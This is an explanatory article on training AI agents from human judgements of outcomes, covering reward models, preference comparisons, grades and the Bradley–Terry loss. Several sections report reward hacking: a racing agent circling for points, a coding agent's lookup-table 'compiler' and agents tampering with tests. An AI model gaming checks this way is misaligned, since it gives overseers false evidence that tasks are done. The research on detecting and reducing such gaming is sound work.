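# Learning reward functions from human judgements of outcomes

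## Reinforcement learning and tasks that no program can score

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. In a video game, the score can often serve as this number, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write code that produces a sensible number. People can still judge how good a result is, or which of two results is better, so engineers can train a second program to predict those judgements and use its predictions in place of a score. Researchers have trained simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models this way.

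### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner, called the *agent*, acts on an *environment*, such as a chessboard, a simulated room, or a computer with a half-finished code project on it. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, such as the pixels on a screen, and picks an *action*, and the environment changes. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, so learning means adjusting the network's numerical weights. A *trajectory*, or episode, is the full record of observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

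The *reward* is a number that arrives at each step. To get a mark for the whole attempt, the simplest method in OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening lesson of its course Spinning Up, is to add the rewards up. The sum is the *return*:

$$R(\tau) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T$$

where τ is the trajectory, r with a subscript is the reward at that step, and T is the last step. A chess program might receive 0 for every move and 1 at the end if it wins, which makes the return of a won game 1 and of any other game 0. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t for some γ just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value.

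Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the same policy can do well on one attempt and badly on the next. The goal of training is therefore to maximise the *expected* return, the average over all the trajectories that the policy might produce (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The computer runs the policy many times and adjusts the weights to make actions that tended to precede high returns more likely. The designers may know clearly what behaviour they want, but the algorithm works from the reward.

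### Rewards that code can compute

A *programmatic reward* comes from code. The rules of chess define checkmate exactly, so a short program can read the final position and report who won. In software, a unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the output. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which builds Alibaba's language models, describes how the team turns such tests into thousands of rewards. Its pipeline takes a fix that programmers made to a real project, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its broken state. It then builds a script that runs the tests, and keeps the script only if it fails on the broken project and passes on the fixed one. The script's result, pass or fail, determines the reward for an agent that attempts the fix.

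*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds mathematical answers, formal proofs and factual questions with a database entry to the tasks that a program can score. Recent work on language models usually calls the rewards for such tasks *verifiable rewards*, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reserves that term for signals that a program computes without a human or a second neural network. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to training on these rewards, but its own subject, open-ended writing, has no such checker.

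Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks, has some tasks that a program can score and others that no program can. Making a diamond shovel is hard but trivial to score, because it requires a fixed series of materials and tools, and the game's software registers each one as it enters the player's inventory. The shovel task in the *BEDD* (2023) benchmark therefore rewards the agent each time it obtains the next item in the series.

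MakeWaterfall is one of four Minecraft tasks that Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*. Each task has a description in English and no reward. In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts among steep hills with two buckets of water, a snowball and some tools for getting about. It has to create a waterfall and then take a scenic photograph of it. Minecraft has no camera, so throwing the snowball counts as taking the photograph. Making the waterfall is the easy part, since one bucket poured in the right place produces a large one. Human judges then consider whether there is a waterfall and how pleasing the picture is. The official wording, which *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) reproduces, asks for a "beautiful waterfall".

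A program with access to the game's internal data could measure some of this. It could count blocks of falling water, measure the drop, and check that the agent was facing the right way when it threw the snowball. But an agent could pass all of these checks with a trickle down a dirt bank, half hidden behind a tree. The programmer could add a rule about trees, but "scenic" also depends on the light, the distance, what else is in the frame and how these combine, and nobody has a list of rules that settles it. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) say in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that they picked the tasks because reward functions for them are "too hard to write down".

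The 2021 proposal makes the same point about summaries of articles. A good summary keeps the most important details, which depend on the article and on why somebody wants it shortened. Code can count the words and check that the names match, but these checks miss most of what a reader cares about. Open-ended tasks also tend to have many different good answers, and an answer can succeed in one respect while failing in another. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) treats this difficulty as central to the problem.

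Another reason for choosing Minecraft was that nothing in its open landscape steers an agent towards a task such as photographing waterfalls, so all of the information about the task has to come from people. In many Atari games, by contrast, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, so the game itself pushes agents towards good play. Shah and colleagues point to agents that trained on curiosity alone, without seeing the score, and still tended to score well.

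### How a written reward goes wrong

For a task like this, a programmer will usually choose a reward that is easy to measure and roughly tracks the goal. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the best-known account of what can result. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players understand the aim as finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough.

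The agent ended up in an isolated lagoon, steering in a wide circle timed to hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. The return is a plain sum, so by the measure the programmers had chosen, hitting three targets over and over was worth more than hitting every target on the course once.

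In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but not its purpose. They attribute the boat's circling to points awarded along the way, which can change which policy is best. Rewarding only the end result does not always prevent the problem. In another of their cases, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead. The designers had missed two other conditions for stacking: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the blue block.

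The problem persists beyond toy examples. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest of which was an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and tests that the agents could run while they worked. A second, hidden set of tests combined the same features as a real user would. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests on every task, yet many of their programs failed hidden ones. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a lookup table of the test inputs. That is clearly reward hacking, but Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking, which seems too broad, since an honest programmer's features can also break when combined.

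It is less clear whether more capable agents make this problem better or worse. Krakovna and colleagues expected stronger algorithms to find loopholes that weaker ones miss. In the SpecBench results, more capable models have smaller gaps, though no gap reaches zero. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied the effect of training instead of general ability. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and code with programmatic rewards. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws in its instructions more often, by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may come from greater competence, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. This finding and the SpecBench results can both be true, because stronger models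 have less need of shortcuts even though training on a flawed score makes shortcuts more common.

Programmers can repair a reward when they see how it fails. On three sets of coding tasks, the Qwen Team's agent "solved" 28.57% of problems by illegitimate means, such as tampering with the tests or looking up the original fix. The team cut this share to 0.56% by monitoring the agent's trajectories and having a language model screen out tasks whose tests did not match their instructions. Deciding whether a test matches an instruction takes judgement, so even in coding, where programmatic rewards work best, the repair went beyond what a fixed test could do. The waterfall task has no adequate test to begin with.

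### A learned model in place of the score

An agent that has no reward function can instead learn by copying demonstrations. The BASALT organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task, and a simple agent they had trained to imitate those people. On MakeWaterfall, the agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one, presumably because pouring the water makes up a tiny fraction of the actions in a recording. Some tasks can't be demonstrated at all. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. A person may be unable to steer the robot through a movement but still able to recognise when it has done the movement correctly.

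Having a person give the rewards directly would avoid this problem and fits the theory of reinforcement learning, but it would take too much of that person's time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Watching a thousand hours of waterfall attempts at normal speed would take a judge 25 40-hour weeks. That is for one training run on one task, and the judge would have to start again each time the engineers changed a setting and retrained. The BASALT rules allowed ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks together.

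People judge a small part of what the agent does, and a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts their judgements, supplies the reward for the rest. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This feedback took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time per task.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this arrangement the basis of a research programme at DeepMind. For the waterfall, training would run roughly as follows. The policy makes a batch of attempts, most of them bad. A judge watches a few of the videos and says which are better. The reward model is trained until its scores agree with those judgements, and then it scores all the attempts, including the many that nobody watched. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates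 the policy to raise those scores. The judge then compares some of the updated policy's attempts, and the reward model and the policy continue training side by side.

Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "What?" from the "How?". The reward model learns what counts as a good waterfall, and the policy learns how to make one. If the agent keeps producing ugly pictures, engineers can look for the fault by checking the scores the reward model gave those pictures. If the scores are high, the reward model has learned the wrong standard and needs more or better judgements. If they are low, the reward model may be sound and the policy has not yet learned to make pictures that score well. Engineers can also swap in a stronger learning algorithm without redesigning the scheme.

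The danger that the boat illustrates remains, because training now pushes the policy towards a high score from the reward model, just as it pushed the boat towards points. Leike and colleagues warn that the agent may settle on a degenerate solution if the model captures most but not all of what the user wants, and they present the approach as a research direction with no guarantee of success. They assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from the amount of feedback that people can realistically give. They also assume that, for many tasks worth solving, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it, which is the hope behind the whole method.

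## What counts as judging an outcome

A person could help train the waterfall agent by saying whether its finished photograph is any good. They could also judge the whole attempt or two seconds of it, press a button whenever the agent does something sensible, or make a waterfall themselves. These methods require different knowledge. Anyone with an eye for scenery can judge the photograph, but making a waterfall takes some skill at Minecraft.

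### How much, when and in what form

Kinds of human feedback differ in how much of an attempt the person sees, whether they respond before or after they know its consequences, and what form the response takes. An *outcome judgement* is a person's verdict on a completed attempt, given after seeing what it produced. It can be a single word, a grade, or a choice between two attempts.

Some outcomes can be judged from the final state, while others require the whole trajectory. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tested *APRIL*, an early system that learned from rankings of an agent's attempts, on one task of each kind. In the first, the policy chose drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over twelve months, and the judge preferred the treatment that left the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity at the end. In the second, a car had to reach the top of a mountain, and the judge preferred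 the attempt that got there soonest or, if none did, came closest at any point. The car's final position was not enough to judge this, because the car might have nearly reached the top and rolled back.

The simplest verdict is a single "good" or "bad" at the end of each attempt. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) study this kind of feedback in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*. Their example is a robot that has to fold a pile of clothes. It is unclear what reward each arm movement deserves, but fairly easy to check whether the clothes are folded.

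APRIL's judge instead says whether a new attempt is better than the best one so far. This is also a choice between two answers, but it can help earlier in training. When every attempt fails, a good-or-bad verdict is the same each time, while a judge may still see that one waterfall is less bad than another. However, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, warn that the first attempts are hard to tell apart and that judges are more likely to make mistakes on them. Grades carry more detail than either form, but Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

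Other fields had people choose results by eye before reinforcement learning did. In *interactive evolution*, a program produces a batch of pictures or designs, a person selects the ones they like, and the program varies those to make the next batch. Picbreeder, a website described in 2008, let visitors collaborate on breeding pictures this way. Akrour and colleagues trace their approach to computer graphics research from 2007, in which users ranked pairs of rendered images because no computable function captured what looked right. That research already fitted a model to the rankings, and without such a model a person has to look at every new batch.

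### Demonstrations and examples of the goal

An agent can copy a demonstration directly, as the BASALT organisers' agent did, or an algorithm can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to work out a reward function from it. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe an algorithm that looks for a reward function that rates the demonstrated behaviour highest, trains a policy on it, compares the policy's behaviour with the demonstration, and repeats. This also produces a reward function, but the person must already be able to do the task well when training starts, and must have some way of controlling the agent's body.

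When people can provide a good demonstration, it is more useful than a ranking. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round on the cancer task and in about its seventh on the mountain task. APRIL needed about fifteen rankings to catch up on each task, but it started with no example of success, and each ranking indicated only whether the latest attempt had beaten the previous best. In their 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues ordered the kinds of feedback from most to least expertise required: assigning a reward to every possible state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts.

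A person can also supply examples of the goal, such as photographs of good waterfalls, from which a model learns to recognise success. Leike and colleagues include such examples among the kinds of feedback that can train a reward model. The person must have examples and know what success looks like but, as with outcome judgements, need not know how to achieve it. However, the person never looks at what the agent did, so the model cannot learn from the examples alone which of two half-finished waterfalls is better. Nor can the person correct the agent when it finds something that resembles the photographs but is worthless.

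### Feedback on single actions

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. A model learns to predict this signal for each action in each situation, and the agent picks the action with the highest prediction. An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up rewards over future steps, but a TAMER agent does not, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken the action's long-term effects into account.

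They count this as an advantage, because it spares the agent the problem of *credit assignment*, working out which actions were responsible for a good or bad result. But somebody still has to solve that problem, and under TAMER it is the trainer. The difficulty is that an action's value depends on what follows it. Researchers write this value as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

which stands for the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows policy π. Picking up a bucket of water is valuable if the agent goes on to pour it over a cliff, and useless if it then wanders off. Zhang and colleagues read TAMER's feedback as an estimate of this quantity, with π as the policy that the trainer wants the agent to learn. A trainer whose own idea of good play is mediocre will therefore teach mediocre play.

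Leike and colleagues mention a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game around. A trainer who rated each move would probably have marked it down, but one who judged only the result would have rewarded the game without needing to understand the move. The learning algorithm would then have to determine which moves had helped.

People's ratings of actions also depend on what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50, for punishment, to 50, for praise. In the first two rounds, the dog walked through the green squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route, depending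 on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. Participants rated its first step 9.8 on average if their dog had been crossing the green squares, −18.3 if it had been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

The method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, COACH, treats a rating as an estimate of the *advantage*:

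$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here π is the agent's current policy and V is the expected return from following it. The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's normal behaviour, so the trainer has to know what the agent normally does as well as where the action will lead. The trainer also has to respond quickly. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the robot in these experiments made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a rating arrived. COACH allows for this delay by applying each rating to earlier actions.

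According to Leike and colleagues, feedback of this kind, like a demonstration, requires the person to know how to produce approximately optimal behaviour. For COACH that seems too strong at the start of training, when a participant who doesn't know the shortest route can still see that walking round the green squares is better than walking through them. As the agent improves, however, the trainer has to tell the best action from the second best, which does require that knowledge.

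Knox and Stone point out that a trainer only has to judge, and can rate the flight of a simulated helicopter that they could not fly. Zhang and colleagues report that agents trained by action feedback on the Atari game Bowling played better than their trainers. The trainer's own performance therefore does not limit the agent's. However, the effect of a throw in Bowling appears within seconds, and a person can recognise a good throw without having the timing to make it. The result provides little evidence about actions whose effects appear much later.

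### One verdict per attempt or one per step

Researchers working on language models make a related distinction between outcome supervision and process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025) defines *outcome supervision* as revealing only the total reward for a complete trajectory, and *process supervision* as providing a reward for each step. It classes learning from human preferences as outcome supervision. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that under outcome supervision the learner can still see every intermediate step, but has no label for whether the step was correct. So even a judge who watches an entire waterfall video closely is supplying outcome supervision if they give only one verdict.

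A person labelling the steps of a mathematical argument must be able to check each one. This can take less knowledge than solving the problem, because the person can confirm that one line follows from the line above without knowing where the argument is going. But a valid line can lead nowhere, and marking it down for that reason requires the same foresight as rating a chess move. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) notes that somebody who evaluates a step may be judging the step itself or its results. Process supervision also takes a lot of work, since an expert or a formal checker has to go through every step of every attempt.

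### Short clips

Christiano and colleagues showed their judges pairs of *segments*, which are pieces of longer trajectories, whereas Akrour and colleagues had shown whole attempts. The segments lasted one to two seconds, and a judge took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they gathered about a hundred times more comparisons than Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times the human time.

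An answer about a whole attempt can provide more information than one about a short clip, so this does not make short clips ten times better. APRIL needed only a couple of dozen rankings, and a small humanoid robot in the 2014 experiments learned to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, after 10 comparisons in a simple version of the task and 24 in a harder one. The tasks also differed greatly. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and agents that played Atari games, while the earlier work used small problems and hand-chosen features. A program stood in for the judge in APRIL's tests, so the human time for APRIL is presumably an estimate.

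Comparisons within the later experiments are a better guide to clip length. The reward model learned more from a longer clip than from a shorter one, but less per frame. Judges needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their judging time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. On the simulated robots, it would have taken significantly more comparisons of single frames to match the results from clips.

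Akrour and colleagues say that long attempts make rankings less reliable, and that an unfavourable verdict usually concerns only one or two parts of the performance. They suggest that a robot might one day ask whether the person disliked its dancing or its running. When people judge clips instead, their complaint already applies to only a second or two of behaviour.

A clip is a borderline case because the judge sees the immediate effects of the actions in it but not how the attempt ends. How close it comes to showing an outcome depends on how soon the task's results become visible. Two seconds are enough to see whether a robot is running or has fallen over, but two seconds of a waterfall attempt may show only somebody crossing a hill with a bucket, and the judge has to guess where they are going. Clips also start from different situations, so one may look better only because it began in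 a better place. On the Atari game Qbert, the agent trained by human judges never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that the game's short clips were confusing.

### Hard cases

Judging an outcome means giving one verdict on a finished solution, whether the judge sees only the final answer or also the working. The verdicts can differ. If a student makes two mistakes that cancel out, a judge who sees only the answer will approve the solution, but one who reads the working may not. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compared outcome and process supervision on mathematics problems, used both final-answer checks and verdicts from a large reward model, which was better at catching correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning. The paper prefers the reward model's verdicts as the basis for comparison but acknowledges that this choice is debatable. Results for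 "outcome supervision" are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the judge saw.

When the agent is building a house, a round window may suit the house if the other windows are round and spoil it if they are square, so the window can't be valued when it goes in. The judge has to see the finished house, because clips of the building work or a fixed score for each window would miss how the windows go together. The theory of Chatterji and colleagues allows for such cases, because the verdict can depend on the whole attempt and need not be a sum of rewards for each step. The best next action may then depend on what the agent did earlier as well as on the current state.

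Advice is harder to classify. If somebody asks a language model whether to change careers, the attempt ends with the reply, but the value of the reply may not show for a year. A judge who rates it the same day is judging a finished text and only forecasting what the advice will lead to. Leike and colleagues list delayed effects as one reason people may be unable to evaluate an outcome without help, giving the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. Feedback given in hindsight would be based on real consequences instead of a forecast, but training would have to wait for it, and by then luck and other people's decisions would also have shaped the result.

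A judge who sees all of a yes-or-no answer may still learn almost nothing from it. Suppose an agent is asked whether 8,051 has any factors besides 1 and itself, and answers "yes". To judge that answer, a person has to look for factors, which is the task the agent was given. Leike and colleagues accept such questions as an exception to their assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation. If the agent adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, the judge only has to multiply the two numbers to check the answer.

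## From human judgements to a reward function

A judge who watches two clips of waterfall attempts says only which one they prefer. The reward model has to turn many such answers into a number for every step the agent takes. The usual method treats the reward as a hidden quantity that affects how probable each answer is. Training then searches for the rewards that make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

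### From two clips to a probability

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a predicted reward. Adding these predictions over a clip gives the clip a score, S. Now give each clip a weight of e to the power S, and suppose that the judge picks a clip with a probability proportional to its weight:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}}$$

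The left side stands for the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by its numerator gives

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. The assumption that people choose this way is called the *Bradley–Terry model*, after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Clips with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and every extra point of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Chess players' Elo ratings work the same way, with a reward difference of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

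If the predicted rewards add up to 3 for one clip and 2 for the other, the formula gives a probability of 0.731 that the judge prefers the first. The predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference grows, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability in this example to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.708.

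The *cross-entropy loss* measures how badly the predictions fit the answers:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons. If the judge preferred clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the judge preferred clip 2, the values are swapped. With a prediction of 0.731, an answer for the first clip adds 0.31 to the loss and an answer for the second adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the total, and answers that were predicted to be unlikely affect the weights more than likely ones. The allowance for random answers limits the effect of unlikely answers, including careless clicks. When a judge picks a clip that is 10 points behind, the answer adds 10 to the loss without the allowance and about 3 with it.

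The loss depends only on each clip's total reward, so the network has to learn the rewards of single steps from many different clips. Direct preference optimisation, a method for language models, uses the same formula but fits the policy to the comparisons without training a separate reward model.

### Ties, ensembles and the choice of pairs

Judges could also rate two clips as equally good or say they could not compare them. For a tie, Christiano and colleagues set μ₁ and μ₂ to one half each, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. They discarded pairs that the judge could not compare, because being unable to choose isn't evidence that the clips are equally good.

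A large network can memorise a few hundred comparisons without learning anything that carries over to new clips. To guard against this, Christiano and colleagues usually trained an *ensemble* of three networks and averaged their predictions. Each network was trained on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. For each network they also held back a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, which is roughly the share that such a draw misses. They tuned a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on the held-back comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, since a much higher ratio would have been a sign of memorising.

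The three networks could produce rewards on different scales, so Christiano and colleagues normalised each one's output before averaging. They also shifted and rescaled the combined reward to have a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing it to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The program also used the ensemble to choose which clips to show people. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each network predict which clip the judge would prefer, and sent the judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks predict a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance that the judge will prefer the first clip, the judge's answer will correct at least one of them. If all three predict 0.9, the answer will probably change them little.

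Choosing the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most gave worse results on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Human confusion can't be the reason, because a program answered the questions in these tests and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Perhaps the networks disagree most about very unusual clips, which leaves fewer questions about ordinary behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would rather choose each pair by how useful they expect its answer to be.

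### Good-or-bad verdicts and grades

A single verdict on a whole attempt needs a different formula, because there is no second attempt to subtract. Chatterji and colleagues describe a trajectory τ by a list of known features, φ(τ), which for a waterfall might include its height and width. The probability of the verdict "good" is

$$P(\text{good} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

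where w is a list of unknown weights, one for each feature, and the dot means multiplying the lists item by item and adding up. The loss is again cross-entropy, plus a penalty on large weights. A score of zero now has a meaning: the judge is as likely to call the attempt good as bad. Comparisons provide no such fixed point.

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend this to K grades, numbered from 0 to K − 1. Each grade i has its own list of weights:

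$$P(\text{grade } i \mid \tau) = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} e^{w_j \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

Training minimises the average of −log P over the grades the judge gave. The reward for an attempt is then its expected grade. If a waterfall has a 10% chance of grade 0, 20% of grade 1, 40% of grade 2 and 30% of grade 3, its reward is 1.9. With only two grades, the formula reduces to the one for good-or-bad verdicts. Oddly, the formula for the probabilities doesn't use the order of the grades, which matters only in the last step, when the grades are averaged as numbers.

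A comparison can convey at most one bit of information, and the judge must look at two attempts to make it. A grade on a four-point scale can convey up to two bits about a single attempt, but only if the judge uses all four grades about equally often and applies them consistently. Grades are therefore most useful for sorting a mixed batch. Once nearly every waterfall gets the top grade, grades convey as little as good-or-bad verdicts do when every attempt fails. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that once the leading candidates have been identified, comparisons can be far better than thumbs-up ratings at ranking them.

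*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that a fine ranking takes many more grades than comparisons when the judges' thresholds between grades are unknown, even if the judges never make mistakes. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) finds that mixing grades and comparisons makes better use of a fixed budget than using either alone when the scores of the best items matter most and the comparisons concentrate on those items.

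Researchers disagree about whether ratings or comparisons are easier to give. Elahi and colleagues say that grades are easy for people, but they tested their method on simulated grades in small grid worlds. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* says that ratings can be cheaper and easier than comparisons, while *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* cites studies in which comparisons took less mental effort and stayed more consistent over time. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) says only that comparisons are widely used because people assume they are easier. The difficulty of rating probably depends largely on the scale, since a thumbs-up takes only a moment, but a judge using a ten-point scale has to remember how they scored earlier outcomes to stay consistent.

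In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that people often graded simulated robots' attempts differently even when the attempts had earned similar returns. Agents trained on these grades still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated grades, so inconsistent grades can be good enough for training, at least on tasks this simple.

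Comparisons can be a better training signal than scores, even when the scores are perfect. Christiano and colleagues trained one version of their reward model on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. This version did much worse on the simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither version was consistently better.

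### What the answers leave undetermined

Even an unlimited number of comparisons may fit several different reward functions. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the score of every two-second clip by the same amount, so the differences between clips don't change. Comparisons of equally long clips therefore cannot determine the zero point of the reward.

This does no harm if every attempt lasts the same number of steps, but it can be disastrous if the agent can end an attempt early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers a task in which the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each reward turns the loss into a gain of one point per step, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal for ever. Both versions predict the same comparisons. Christiano and colleagues removed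 early endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal what the task is. Knox and colleagues suspect that the zero-point problem is another reason researchers so often fix the length of attempts.

The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous. Doubling all the rewards doubles every difference between them, which makes the predicted judge more decisive. Large rewards with a careless judge can therefore produce the same judgements as small rewards with a careful one. The best policy is the same in both cases, so this ambiguity doesn't affect which policy to choose.

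Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data leave open. One of the changes they consider is *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to every situation and alters the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

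Here γ is the discount factor. If Φ is high near cliffs, the agent gains a bonus for approaching one and loses it on leaving. Over a whole attempt the intermediate terms cancel, and if all starting situations have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount. The change therefore can't be detected by comparing whole attempts, but it also doesn't affect which policy is best.

Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of clips determine the reward of every possible step if the judge compares clips of every length, including empty ones. Comparing a clip with an empty one means judging whether it is better than nothing, which fixes the reward's zero point. The proof also requires infinitely many answers from a judge who errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts.

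A gamble used by Knox and colleagues shows why inferring rewards from judgements depends on the judge's errors. The agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. A loss is worth −10, so the gamble is worth taking if a win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A judge who sees only the results and never makes a mistake will prefer winning to safety and safety to losing in both cases, so the answers do not show whether the agent should gamble. If the judge sometimes makes mistakes, they will be less frequent when two results differ more in value, so their frequency shows how large the difference is.

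In practice the signal may be too weak to use. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and once in 8,100 if it were 9. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, the judge would prefer winning 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, a difference we could detect with a few thousand answers. Even then, the inference works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed curve, and Skalse and colleagues expect real data to violate such assumptions.

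### Summed reward or regret

So far the judge has compared clips by the reward collected in them. Knox and colleagues dispute that people do this. They propose that people instead judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, a quantity they call *regret*:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The sum is over the steps of a clip σ. V and Q are the expected returns from the advantage formula, but the star means the agent acts as well as possible from then on. The probability of preferring clip 1 is the logistic function applied to the difference in regret, clip 2's minus clip 1's.

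Suppose a robot starts five steps from a door and loses a point for every step it takes until it gets there. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in another it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward account predicts that the judge will be indifferent. The first clip has no regret. In the second, each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it, so the regret is 4. The regret account predicts that the judge will prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which is surely closer to what people would do. Knox and colleagues also describe a car that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash and another that speeds towards a wall in a clip that ends before the impact. Few people would prefer the second car's driving, even though it has lost no points by the end of the clip.

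To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Moving cost money, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. After discarding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 with summed reward and 0.57 with regret, against 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability given to the answer a person chose was therefore about 54% with summed reward and 57% with regret. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. When Knox and colleagues learned reward functions from the answers, regret led to near-optimal driving more often with small sets of comparisons, while both methods always led to it with large sets.

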